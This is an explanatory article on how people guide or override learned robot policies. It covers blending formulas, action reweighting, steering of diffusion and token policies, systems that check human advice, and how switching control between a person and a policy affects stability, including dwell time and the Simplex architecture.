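# Human intervention in learned autonomous policies: guidance, override, and their effects on stability and learning

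## What is the difference between guiding a learned policy and overriding it?

A learned policy is a rule, acquired from data or from trial and error, that a robot, vehicle or software agent uses to choose its actions. People supervise many learned policies while they run, because a policy that does well in familiar conditions can fail when an object is in an unfamiliar place. An intervention is any human input that changes, or is meant to change, what a running policy does. Soft guidance influences the action but leaves part of the decision to the policy, while a hard override replaces the policy's action entirely.

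If a robot arm reaching for a pen in a cup drifts to the left of the cup, a supervisor with a gamepad can guide it by blending her commands with the policy's, or override the policy by driving the arm herself until it is back on course. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested both options on a real arm, with a policy that stayed the same throughout. The policy alone succeeded in 8.3% of trials, and people driving the arm alone succeeded in 34.5%. The success rate was 77.4% when people could take over from the policy whenever they wished, and 64.3% with an equal mix of the two commands. In simulation, on different tasks, takeover succeeded in 65.5% of trials, while the equal mix and people driving alone both succeeded in 44.0%.

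### The basic vocabulary

A policy runs in a loop. The system's *state* is the set of variables that describe its situation, such as the angles of the arm's joints and the position of the pen. The policy takes in the state, or whatever the cameras and sensors capture of it, and returns an *action*, such as a velocity for the hand. The action changes the state, and the loop repeats. The real arm in *SAPS* ran this loop 15 times a second.

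There are two main ways to acquire a policy. In *imitation learning*, the policy learns to copy recorded human demonstrations. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) explain a known weakness of this method in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*. Small errors carry the robot into situations that the demonstrations do not cover, where the errors compound. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy tries actions and receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result, and training shifts it toward actions that bring more reward over the long run. Rewards are hard to write well, and trial and error with a real robot can end in a collision.

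Many reinforcement learners have two parts. The *actor* is the policy. The *critic* estimates how much reward will follow an action in a given state, and training adjusts the actor toward the actions that the critic rates highly. Both learn from a *replay buffer*, which stores the state, action, reward and next state from each past step. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated running robot whose buffer holds up to 100,000 steps, of which a typical update draws 256 at random.

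Finally, learning methods differ in whose actions they can use. *On-policy* methods learn only from actions that the current policy took. *Off-policy* methods can also learn from actions from other sources. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists human demonstrators as one such source, but warns that off-policy methods can be less stable and slower to converge. The difference matters once a person intervenes, because the buffer then contains actions that the policy did not choose.

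### The blending formula

One line of arithmetic covers both of the supervisor's options:

executed action = (1 − λ) × policy action + λ × human action

The *executed action* is what the system does. The *intended action* is the policy's action, what the system would have done if left alone. The *authority weight* λ (lambda) is the human's share, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) writes the formula in this form, but with an automatic safe controller in the human's place. Some other papers, including *SAPS*, use their symbol for the policy's share, so 1 means full autonomy. Before the current wave of robot learning, *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) already described the idea as the de facto standard for shared control, widely used in assistive wheelchairs.

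Suppose a policy steers a vehicle 10° to the left (−10°), the human steers 20° to the right (+20°), and λ is 0.25. The executed action is 0.75 × (−10°) + 0.25 × 20° = −2.5°. The vehicle still turns left, even though the human steered twice as sharply to the right. It would turn right only if λ were above one third. With λ at 0.5, equal and opposite commands cancel out. Zhou and colleagues suspect that something like this explains why the equal mix did not reduce workload in simulation, where one task required a long movement directly against the policy's.

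In a hard override, λ jumps between 0 and 1. The *gate* is the rule or person that determines when it jumps, and the *handback* is the return of control to the policy. In Peng and colleagues' method, the software checks every 0.2 seconds whether the person is intervening and sends the robot either the person's command or the policy's. Blending uses values of λ between 0 and 1. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats takeover as a special case of blending in which the policy's share drops to zero while the person intervenes.

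Averaging the policy's command with the person's can produce a bad command, and no choice of λ fully removes this problem. Cao and colleagues point out that if a robot's motors accept any command within a certain range, they also accept a mix of two such commands, but the mix may not be sensible. If the policy is heading left around an obstacle and the person wants to go right, the average can send the robot straight into it. Zhou and colleagues list this among the failures of their own method.

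### Guidance that the formula leaves out

The formula requires a human action as input, but a lot of guidance doesn't include one. A person working remotely may answer a query sent by a stopped driverless vehicle or suggest a route, while the vehicle still steers itself. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) defines advice as teaching signals that a person can give without executing the task. It divides advice given during a task into guidance, which concerns future actions, and feedback, which concerns past ones. Feedback can be evaluative ("that was bad", or a numerical reward) or corrective ("you should have turned right"). A reward given after an action can change only later actions, through learning.

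Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, give an example of guidance. A simulated vehicle crosses a frozen lake laid out as a grid, and a human adviser marks one cell as likely not beneficial because it has a hole. This makes the policy less likely to move the vehicle into that cell from the neighbouring ones. The adviser never chooses a move, and can specify how uncertain the advice is.

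In a middle case, the person supplies a command but the system never averages it with the robot's. *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023) contrasts blending, where the two commands are produced in parallel and combined at the end, with "policy shaping", where the human's command is one of the inputs the robot uses to compute its own action. Only that action reaches the motors. No single λ describes such a system, because the same push on the joystick may change the action a lot in one state and hardly at all in another.

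### What "soft" and "hard" run together

The distinction between guiding and overriding combines three questions: who has the final say, how much the executed action changes, and whether the policy is different afterwards. A system can resemble overriding in one of these respects and guiding in another.

The person has the final say under takeover, but nobody really does under a fixed equal mix, because the policy's half stays in the command whatever the person does. Adaptive mixes are harder to classify. One version in *SAPS* sets the shares by the angle between the two commands. The policy gets about 99.8% of the control when they point the same way, each side gets half when they are at right angles, and the person gets 99.8% when they are directly opposed. So a method that most people would call soft becomes, in practice, an override when the two disagree most. Smith and colleagues measured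 how long the arm took to move roughly as the person commanded on a simulated coffee-making task. The median was 0.15 seconds with takeover, 0.20 with their adaptive mix and 1.15 with a fixed equal mix.

An intervention can have the final say and still change very little. A *safety filter* is an automatic mechanism that changes or replaces actions it rates as unsafe. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes filters that leave acceptable commands unchanged and alter the others as little as possible. Such a filter can overrule every command and still move the steering by only a degree, while a suggested route can turn a vehicle around if the policy follows it.

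The smallest change to a policy's command is not always the safest. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compared several fallbacks for a robot whose danger depends on how close its load comes to a battery's terminals. The filters that stayed near the policy's command left considerably more hazard than a full retreat, because a minimal correction can leave the load at the edge of the danger zone. They also produced no measurable gain in task success.

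Whether to change the policy after an intervention is a separate design decision. *SAPS* leaves the policy unchanged, so an arm that drifts left will keep doing so. Smith and colleagues blend human and policy actions in a similar way, but retrain the policy on the blended actions. After five rounds, their policy, working without human help, succeeded in 50% of trials at scooping almonds and 70% at stowing a can in a cupboard, compared with 15% and 40% for policies retrained on full takeovers.

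The training signal from an intervention may also be softer or harder than the intervention itself. In *OHP-RL* (2026), a full override gives the human complete control of the action, but the learner stores it partly as a preference for the human's action over the policy's, which is a milder signal. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) simulated users who nudged a robot's action 30% of the way toward their own choice. The robot's own action then made up 70% of each recorded "correction", whereas a takeover would have recorded only the user's action.

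### Two kinds of stability and two kinds of adaptation

"Stable" also has two meanings in this field. *Closed-loop stability* means that the running system's motion stays bounded and settles, under whoever controls it. A car is stable in this sense if it returns to the middle of its lane after a gust of wind instead of weaving wider with every correction. Control engineers prove this kind of stability, where they can, by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system moves. Vernade and colleagues stress that finding such a function takes skill and experience.

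*Learning stability* means that the policy keeps improving during training and does not stall, oscillate or diverge. Guarantees of this are scarcer. Vernade and colleagues note that the standard critic update can diverge when the critic is a neural network, and that popular actor-critic algorithms have no guarantee against this.

The running system and the learning process can each become unstable without the other. A person with full control can hold a car steady in its lane while the policy training in the background gets worse and worse, and a policy whose training ended long ago can start to weave on an icy road. But the two can also interact. *MAD* (2025) points out that a half-trained policy can make the running system unstable, which may disrupt the learning process entirely.

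*Adaptation*, meaning lasting change that results from interventions, likewise happens in two places. The policy adapts when training uses the corrections, and the operator adapts when she learns what the policy tends to do and changes her behaviour to suit. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes teaching people these tendencies directly, by having participants watch a robot's paths in sample environments and then predict its path in new ones. It is much less clear how people adapt to shared control over weeks. Smith and colleagues' user study, for example, consisted of a single session.

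It's easy to mistake the effect of a robot's learning for adaptation by its user. Pathak and Krishna describe a robot that can pass through either of two gaps in a wall. If user A teaches it to take the lower gap, user B's later corrections will change because the robot already heads there, even though B has not adapted.

### A person compared with a safety filter

Several of the most informative experiments on overriding use a safety filter in place of a person. Cao and colleagues describe the typical filter as three parts: a monitor that computes a safety margin, a fallback controller that supplies a safe action, and a rule for when to apply it. The rule is usually a switch that executes the policy's action if the margin is above a minimum and the fallback's action otherwise. A human takeover works the same way, with a person's judgement replacing the monitor and a person's command replacing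 the fallback. In both cases, λ jumps from 0 to 1 and the executed action stops depending on the policy. The effects of this jump alone on the machine's motion and the critic's estimates should therefore also occur in human takeovers.

Researchers already use automatic agents in place of human interveners. Peng and colleagues tested their method in simulation with an automatic expert that took over whenever it gave the policy's action a probability below 5%, then used people to intervene on real robots. *UniIntervene++* (2026) uses an automatic agent for much of the intervening and keeps human override as a safety backstop.

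The analogy is weakest on timing. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), the filter took 5.5 to 5.7 milliseconds on average to check and send a command, and 22.2 at most. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews how long drivers need to take over from an automated car. It cites a large analysis in which study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h covers about 75 metres. The comparison is a little unfair to people, since these drivers were often reading or on the phone when the request came, and a supervisor with a hand on the controls may well be faster. But some drivers need far longer than the average, while a filter's response time varies much less.

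People are also inconsistent in ways that a threshold rule does not reproduce. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar et al., 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in after a stretch of stalled progress. The quality of the robot's action at that moment was barely different from its quality when they did not step in. Their corrections were worse than their full demonstrations, and often followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side.

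A filter's weakness is that it covers only what its designers foresaw. In the electrical-switching experiment, the filter rejected one state for 3,069 control cycles in a row, and the arm stood still until the human operator requested a manual return.

So filter experiments are good evidence about what a switch does once it happens, but much weaker evidence about when switches happen or how good the replacement actions are. This weakness can affect which training method looks best. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning algorithms by final success, once with real people and again with simulated supervisors. The rankings matched exactly when the simulated supervisor stepped in after progress stalled, using thresholds tuned on human data. They matched less well when it reacted to single bad actions, as a filter does.

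## How can an operator steer a policy without taking over?

An operator can steer a running policy in four main ways. She can blend her command with the policy's, reweight the policy's possible actions to make those she favours more probable, steer the computation that produces the robot's motion, or give advice about the plan and leave the motion to the policy. Blending works with almost any policy because it needs only the policy's command. Reweighting needs the probability of each action, and steering the computation needs access to its intermediate steps. Advice needs a policy that accepts a route or target as input, and a way to check whether the advice is good.

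### Blending two commands

*Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) showed that many earlier methods for helping people operate robot arms were forms of blending. The paper's own system predicts which object the person is reaching for, plans a motion toward it, and blends this motion with the person's input.

The prediction depends on how efficient the person's movement would be for each possible goal. Suppose the hand started at S and is now at U. For each goal, the robot joins the path already taken from S to U with the best path from U to the goal, then compares the efficiency of this combined path with that of the best path directly from S to the goal. If the movement so far would be a long detour on the way to the bottle, the person probably doesn't want the bottle. In tests, this method identified the right object for much more of the movement than picking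 the object nearest the hand.

The robot also needs a rule for how much to help. Dragan and Srinivasa compared a "timid" rule, under which the robot's share of control grew with its confidence but never became total, with an "aggressive" rule, under which the robot took charge once its confidence passed a threshold. Eight students used both rules to grasp objects in easy and hard positions, and the robot's prediction was wrong at first in half of the tasks. Wrong predictions added 30.1 seconds to a task on average, and the aggressive rule was 19.4 seconds slower overall. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that the aggressive rule would be faster overall if the robot were wrong in less than 16% of cases. That figure is rough because the study had eight participants, and it would presumably change with the task.

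Users quickly noticed when the aggressive robot went for the wrong object. They moved against it, which lowered its confidence and returned control to them. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that the split of control between user and robot should depend on the robot's confidence both in itself and in the user.

Confidence doesn't solve the obstacle problem, though. Suppose a robot is approaching a post. The policy steers to pass it on the left, at −1, and the person steers to pass it on the right, at +1. With equal weights, the executed action is

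0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (+1) = 0,

which is straight into the post. For other weights the result is 2λ − 1. If the post fills the space from −0.5 to +0.5, every λ between 0.25 and 0.75 causes a collision, even though both commands were safe. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) calls such blends "catastrophically suboptimal" and warns that it can be very hard to predict when they will occur.

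A derivation in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* explains why this happens. Suppose the policy's distribution over commands is a single bell curve with variance σ, centred on its most probable command. A second bell curve, with variance γ, describes how far the result may stray from the person's command. The product of the two curves peaks at a weighted average of the two commands, with λ = σ / (σ + γ). Blending is therefore the best compromise when the policy and the person each have a single best command and nearby commands are also acceptable. At the post, the policy's distribution should have two peaks, left and right, with a valley between them. Blending averages only one of these peaks with the person's command, and the result lands in the valley.

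*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) compared blending near obstacles with *hindsight optimization*, a method that chooses actions expected to work well on average across all the goals the person might have. An algorithm searched for a wide range of scenarios under each method and found many collisions under blending. In a user study, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) found that people finished tasks faster and with less input under hindsight optimization than under a standard blending method, but were divided about which they liked because hindsight optimization gave them less control.

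A blending system can avoid the post by moving λ close to 0 or 1 whenever the person's and the policy's commands conflict. But it then stops blending in those cases, as Zhou and colleagues' angle-based mix does.

### Reweighting the policy's options

Instead of averaging two commands, a system can keep all of the policy's options and change how probable each one is:

π′(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp(β · u(a))

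Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and π′ is the probability after guidance. The score u(a) measures how well the action fits what the person wants, and β sets the strength of the guidance. The symbol ∝ means the system divides each result by the total so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that, at the post, the policy goes left with probability 0.49, straight with 0.02 and right with 0.49. The person wants to go right, so u is 1 for right and 0 for the others, and β is 2. The system multiplies the probability of going right by e², about 7.39, to get 3.62. It then divides each value by the new total, 4.13, which gives probabilities of about 0.12 for left, 0.005 for straight and 0.88 for right. The robot will probably go right, as the person wants, and the chance of hitting the post has fallen from 2% to about 0.5%.

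This works because the policy already gives the dangerous option a low probability, but that also makes a mistaken policy hard to correct. Suppose the "post" is really a shadow, and the person wants to go straight. With β at 2, the probability of going straight rises only from 2% to 13%. With β at 5, it rises to 75%, but a mistaken person could then also send the robot into a real post. If the policy gives an action zero probability, no amount of guidance will produce it.

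Some policies always take their most probable action instead of choosing at random. With such a policy, the person's wish to go straight has no effect until β exceeds ln(0.49/0.02), or about 3.2, and above that the policy always goes straight. A small increase in β can therefore turn guidance that does nothing into something very close to an override.

*Phase-Aware Guidance Injection for Recurrent MAPPO in Assembly-Line Disruption Recovery* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how strong this kind of guidance should be. The trained policy scheduled work at five simulated stations, which had to recover from machine faults, absent workers and emergency orders. At each step, every station chose one of four actions, such as doing the most urgent job first or transferring work. The policy gave each action a score, and the guidance added α times a bias to that score before the system converted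 scores to probabilities. This is the formula above, with α as β and the bias as u. The guidance was active only during a disruption and while the line cleared the resulting backlog.

The guidance in this study came from hand-written rules, stored copies of those rules' advice, or a large language model, not from people. Across three sets of simulated disruptions, recovery took an average of 8.10 steps without guidance, and 84.9% of jobs finished on time. With the language model, average recovery time was 6.19 steps and 87.1% of jobs finished on time. With the rules, the figures were 5.27 steps and 89.3%.

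On one of these sets, Huang and colleagues varied α, the strength of the rules' guidance. Recovery took 6.99 steps without guidance, 6.04 with α at 0.5 and 4.18 with α at 4, then rose slightly to 4.70 with α at 5. They suggest that very strong guidance leaves the policy too little room to adapt to local conditions. That's plausible, but a difference of half a step on one set of disruptions is weak evidence that 4 is the best value.

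They also varied what they call guidance quality by randomly discarding some of the stored advice. Recovery time fell smoothly from 6.99 steps with no advice to 4.18 with all of it. However, this only tests missing advice, where the policy did what it would have done anyway. The experiment doesn't measure the effect of wrong advice, which could be much worse than none, especially at the high strengths that worked best here.

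The language model's advice could be fairly infrequent. In a smaller test, asking it every 30 steps instead of every 10 cut queries from 332 to 156, while the recovery time rose only from 6.93 to 7.10. If human advice worked similarly, an operator might supervise several systems, but people may be slower to work out what has changed since they last looked.

### Steering how a policy generates motion

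Many recent robot policies generate motion by starting with random noise and removing it in steps until a smooth sequence of actions remains. *Diffusion* and *flow matching* are the two common versions of this process. *VG-Steer* (2026) explains the basic way to steer it without changing the policy. At each step, the system works out which small change would make the unfinished motion fit the guidance better, and nudges the motion in that direction.

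*Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a person can steer a policy. The person can click on a point in the camera image, and the system favours motions that stay close to that point. They can sketch a path, and the system favours motions that follow it. They can also push the arm, in which case the push replaces the first part of the motion and the policy generates the rest.

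Simple nudging has a problem similar to blending's. It roughly *adds* the person's wish to the policy's preferences, so the result can be a motion that suits the person but that the policy would almost never produce. Wang and colleagues' solution, stochastic sampling, repeats the nudged step several times at each noise level before moving to the next. This makes the result closer to a *product*, which is the reweighting formula applied to whole motions: p(τ) · exp(−ξ(τ, z)), where p(τ) is the policy's probability for a motion τ, and ξ measures how far that motion is from the person's input z.

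They first compared simple nudging and stochastic sampling in a simulated maze, using a policy trained only on collision-free paths. Some of the sketches went through walls. Without steering, 1% of paths hit a wall, and the average distance from the sketch was 0.28. Simple nudging reduced the distance to 0.18 but raised collisions to 6%. Stochastic sampling reduced the distance to 0.12 and kept collisions at 1%.

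The trade-off was worse on a real robot in a toy kitchen. The policy had learned from 60 demonstrations of putting a bowl in a microwave and 60 of putting it in a sink. People watched the robot start one skill, such as opening the microwave, and tried to make it switch to another.

| Method | Did the intended skill | Executed a skill successfully | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38% | 90% | 34% |
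| Click, simple nudging | 37% | 82% | 32% |
| Click, stochastic sampling | 71% | 73% | 55% |
| Push on the arm | 89% | 37% | 30% |

Pushing the arm was the best way to make the robot attempt the right thing, but it led to the fewest useful results, fewer even than not steering at all. Wang and colleagues think this is because a push can put the arm in a position unlike any in the demonstrations, from which the policy hasn't learned to continue. If they had measured only what the robot attempted, pushing would have looked like the best method.

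The timing of the guidance also matters. In a simulated block-stacking task, simple nudging throughout the process made the robot go for the right block 86% of the time, but only 15% of attempts succeeded. When the nudging stopped halfway through, the robot still went for the right block 83% of the time, and 84% of attempts succeeded. The early steps determine roughly where the arm goes and the later ones fill in the details, so a person can choose the block and let the policy work out how to reach it.

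Chan and Kao (2026), in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, steered a policy that generates a motion as a sequence of discrete symbols, called *tokens*. The first tokens describe the broad movement and the later ones add detail. When a person presses a direction key, the system inserts a few tokens for that direction at the start, and the policy completes the sequence. They tested this by asking a robot to pick up "the block" when there were four to choose from. The robot picked the block in the intended direction in 38% of trials with one inserted token, 100% with two or four, and 94% with six. But its path became less direct as more tokens were inserted. The ratio of the straight-line distance to the distance travelled fell from 0.72 with one token to 0.66 with two, 0.60 with four and 0.56 with six. Two tokens seem to have been enough,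 since adding more made the path less direct without improving the choice of block.

Seven people then used the method on household tasks, with four tokens per key press. The robot put a banana in a drawer and closed the drawer in 10% of trials on its own and in 72.5% with steering. The median time fell from 74 to 42 seconds. The keys sent only a fixed speed in one of six directions. Following them directly would probably have slammed the drawer, but the policy slowed down and closed it gently.

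A more basic limitation is that a policy may be unable to produce the motion the person wants. Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPrompt*, argue that reweighting can't help then, because the correction may lie outside the range of actions the policy learned. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (2026) similarly argues that genuine steering has to reach beyond the policy's existing action distribution.

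In *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 42 simulated tasks on which a policy succeeded at most 2% of the time. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, took the place of a human adviser and suggested rough directions. One way to use these suggestions is to generate several motions from the policy and pick the one that best matches the suggested direction. This raised success by at least 10 percentage points on only three tasks, presumably because the policy rarely generated a good motion to pick.

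Tang and colleagues' own method did so on 11 tasks. It takes a crude motion, such as "straight left", runs the policy's generation process backwards to find the noise that would have produced it, and then runs the process forwards again. With a limited number of steps, the two runs don't cancel exactly, so the result is close to the crude motion but more like something the policy would normally do. For example, an arm told to move down may also drift toward an object it can grasp. Executing the crude motions directly made performance worse overall. So steering can reach actions the policy would rarely choose, but it still relies on the policy to make them work. The method also failed to produce a gain of this size on most of the hard tasks.

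Zou and colleagues also start from a draft motion, which a separate small model produces from a click, a drawn line or a rough direction. The system adds noise to this draft, and the policy removes the noise. The amount of noise, γ, ranges from 0, where the robot follows the draft exactly, to 1, where it ignores the draft. The draft's influence does not fall evenly as γ rises, because even a few noise-removal steps can pull the motion strongly toward the policy's usual behaviour, so they modified the method to make the change more gradual. They also increase γ over successive stretches of motion, so that the operator's influence fades unless she steers again.

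Across three policies, the robot moved in the direction the person indicated in at least 97% of interventions. Yet average progress on the tasks ranged from 52% to 90%, compared with 46% to 60% without steering. Following a single instruction is clearly easier than completing a task. Moving in the indicated direction is also easier than switching to the right skill, as the robot had to do in the toy kitchen, so the 97% isn't comparable with Wang and colleagues' 71%.

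All of these dials trade off what the person wants against every other goal, including safety. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) proposes ranking the goals instead of adding them together. A designer could then rank avoiding collisions above following a sketch, and increasing the sketch's strength would not change that order.

### Advice that the policy can refuse

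A person can also influence the robot's plan rather than its motion. In *Action-Sketcher* (2026), the robot draws boxes and arrows on the camera image to show what it is about to do, and a person can correct the drawing before the robot moves. This review takes three to five seconds per step of the task. The person can also redraw a good plan because they prefer another.

Advice at this level leaves the details to the policy, which is useful when the advice is vague. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026), a robot told to move down while its gripper is empty moves toward an object it could grasp, instead of straight down. This works less well when several actions are reasonable, because the command doesn't determine which one the person meant.

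A system can also reject plan-level advice. It turns the person's suggestion into a proposed route or target, checks the resulting plan, and then follows or rejects it. This may make guidance safer than an override, because the system can catch the person's mistakes, but only if the policy has independent evidence that the advice is wrong.

Suppose 10 out of every 100 pieces of advice are wrong. A good check might reject 80% of the wrong advice and 5% of the right advice. The robot then follows 2 wrong pieces and 85.5 right ones, so about 2.3% of the advice it follows is wrong. Now suppose the check rejects 30% of all advice, whether it's right or wrong. The robot follows 7 wrong pieces and 63 right ones, so 10% is still wrong. The robot follows fewer wrong pieces only because it follows less advice overall, and what it does instead may be no better.

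In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) give a precise rule for refusing a person's input, though it applies to individual actions, not plans. An automatic copilot replaces the person's action only if a separate estimate of future reward rates the copilot's action higher for *every* goal the person might have. They prove that the person and copilot together do at least as well as the person alone if the person is near-perfect, and at least as well as the copilot alone if the person is very bad.

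The rule relies on good reward estimates. McMahan and colleagues found that the estimates were poor in unfamiliar states, and the method helped less, unless training began from a wide range of starting states. This is a serious problem for refusal in general, because a policy is most likely to need human advice in unfamiliar states.

The policy's own probabilities are often worse evidence. When a policy has learned from demonstrations, a low probability mostly means that the demonstrators rarely took that action, perhaps because it was dangerous or perhaps because the situation never came up. In Wang and colleagues' maze, low probability predicted collisions well, because none of the training paths went through walls. It would have been misleading in one of Chan and Kao's tests, where the policy picked up the wrong block every time for two of the instructions and steering raised success on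 both to 100%. A policy that could refuse low-probability advice might well have refused the steering that fixed the problem.

A policy usually asks a person for help because it can't interpret the scene, so it has little evidence to check the answer against. This seems to have been true of the driverless car that passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. A useful check would need a source of information unaffected by whatever confused the policy, such as another sensor, a map or a second person.

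Dagenais and David convert uncertain advice into probabilities that shape a policy during training. Each opinion has a degree of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add to 1, along with a prior probability a. The resulting probability is b + a × u. If an adviser thinks a move is bad with disbelief 0.6 and uncertainty 0.4, and the prior is 0.25, the probability is 0 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. If she is certain the move is bad, the probability is 0. This is a sensible way to give hesitant advice less weight, but it doesn't account for whether the advice is correct, so an adviser who is certain but wrong will have more influence than one who is right but unsure.

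## Can switching control between a person and a policy make a system unstable?

Switching control between a person and a policy can make a system unstable, even when the system is stable under either one alone. A controller that eventually settles a system may first push part of its state further from the target. If control switches at the wrong moments, each controller pushes the state outward and is replaced before it can bring the state back, so the system never settles.

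### Two stable controllers, one unstable system

The standard illustration is an example by the control theorist Michael Branicky, which also appears in TU Delft's *Modeling & Control of Hybrid Systems*. The state is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, both zero at the target. Each controller has a matrix that gives their rates of change:

A₁ = [[−1, 10], [−100, −1]]

A₂ = [[−1, 100], [−10, −1]]

Under A₁, for instance, x₁ changes at a rate of −x₁ + 10x₂ per second, and x₂ at a rate of −100x₁ − x₂.

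Under either controller alone, the state circles the target in a spiral that takes 0.2 seconds per turn and shrinks by 63% every second. Each loop is stretched, reaching about 3.2 times as far in the x₂ direction as in the x₁ direction under A₁, and the other way round under A₂.

Suppose the state starts at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 under A₁. A quarter turn later it is at x₁ = 0, x₂ = −3.0, on the long axis of A₁'s stretched loop. If A₁ keeps control, the next quarter turn brings the state back to x₁ = −0.9. If A₂ takes over at x₂ = −3.0, the state is on the short axis of A₂'s loop, and the next quarter turn carries it out to x₁ = −9.1.

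Repeating this means using A₁ in the second and fourth quadrants, where x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs, and A₂ in the first and third, where they have the same sign. The state then grows about threefold every quarter turn, or by a factor of about four billion in one second. Swapping the two controllers makes the state shrink by 70% every quarter turn, much faster than it does under either controller alone. Both cases have the same number of switches, so the timing of the switches makes the difference here.

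Branicky (1993) notes in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* that a human operator might choose the active controller. A person can't switch 20 times a second, but dividing every number in both matrices by 100 stretches a quarter turn to about five seconds and leaves the growth per turn unchanged. An operator who takes over whenever she sees a certain kind of error, and lets go when it passes, could produce this pattern while acting reasonably.

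### What would guarantee stability

In the example, A₁ has the Lyapunov function V₁ = 10x₁² + x₂², an energy-like quantity that A₁ always reduces, and A₂ has V₂ = x₁² + 10x₂². Each controller reduces its own function but greatly increases the other's. During the first quarter turn above, V₁ falls from 10 to 9 while V₂ rises from 1 to 90.

The strongest guarantee is therefore a *common* Lyapunov function, a single energy that both controllers reduce in every state. The system then settles no matter when or how often control switches. TU Delft's course also gives the converse, that if a system settles in this way under every switching pattern, a common Lyapunov function must exist. But it can be hard to find. One pair in the course has a common Lyapunov function, but none of the simple quadratic kind that engineers usually look for. *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Shorten,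 Wirth and colleagues, 2007) describes results showing that deciding whether a switched system is stable can be computationally intractable, or even undecidable, in general.

Another guarantee comes from waiting. Let κ be the rate at which each controller reduces its own energy, and let μ be the largest factor by which one energy function can exceed the other in the same state. If τ seconds pass between switches, the active controller's energy falls by a factor of e^(−κτ). At the switch, the other energy function becomes the relevant one, and its value may be up to μ times higher. Each round therefore multiplies the energy by at most μ × e^(−κτ), which is below 1 if

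τ > ln μ / κ.

In the example, κ is 2 and μ is 10, so switches must be at least 1.15 seconds apart, or nearly six full turns. This minimum is called the *dwell time*. The formula is almost exact for this pair, since switching every 1.14 seconds at the worst moments still makes the state grow by about 1% each time. For many systems, it gives a longer time than necessary. Shorten and colleagues found it "quite remarkable" that researchers had no tight estimate even for simple classes of system.

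The minimum waiting time between switches can also be replaced by an average. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, allow up to N₀ + T/τ switches in any period of length T, where τ is the average waiting time and N₀ is a fixed allowance for bursts. A supervisor could then take and release control several times in a second, as long as she rarely did so overall. However, the required average may be longer than the required minimum. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025), in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, give a counterexample to the assumption that the two are equal.

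When switches come sooner than the guaranteed waiting time, waiting longer between them doesn't always make the system safer. *Sensitivity to switching rates in stochastically switched ODEs* (2013) constructs pairs of stable systems that switch at random times. As the average switching rate rises, the combined system can change between stable and unstable any number of times. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) describes systems that settle under every regularly repeating pattern of switches but aren't guaranteed to settle under arbitrary patterns. Tests with a few regular patterns are therefore weak evidence that a system will be stable when a person, whose timing is irregular, does the switching.

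Branicky's solution is to let a controller regain control only if its energy is no higher than when it last lost control. In the example, V₁ is about 9 when A₁ loses control and about 819 when it gets control back, so this rule would block the switch.

With one person and one policy, it's enough to apply this check at handback. If the policy's energy is never higher at handback than it was at the previous takeover, the state stays within fixed bounds at every takeover, and a stable operator can't take the state far beyond those bounds. This helps because the system can delay a handback, while delaying a takeover could be dangerous.

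All of these guarantees need an energy function for each controller. Nobody has one for a person, whose responses change with fatigue, attention and practice. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that these functions aren't easy to find for learned controllers either. The dwell-time and energy-check guarantees also assume that each controller is stable by itself, but people often take over because the policy is unstable.

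Hespanha and Morse warn that, in a nonlinear system, a minimum waiting time between switches can keep the wrong controller in charge long enough to send the state to infinity. A rule that made a driver wait before grabbing the wheel could therefore cause the instability it was meant to prevent.

### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture*, which Crenshaw (2008) associates with a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, is the main case in which a hard override comes with a stability proof. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. The learned controller doesn't have to be stable, because the proof depends entirely on a simpler backup controller.

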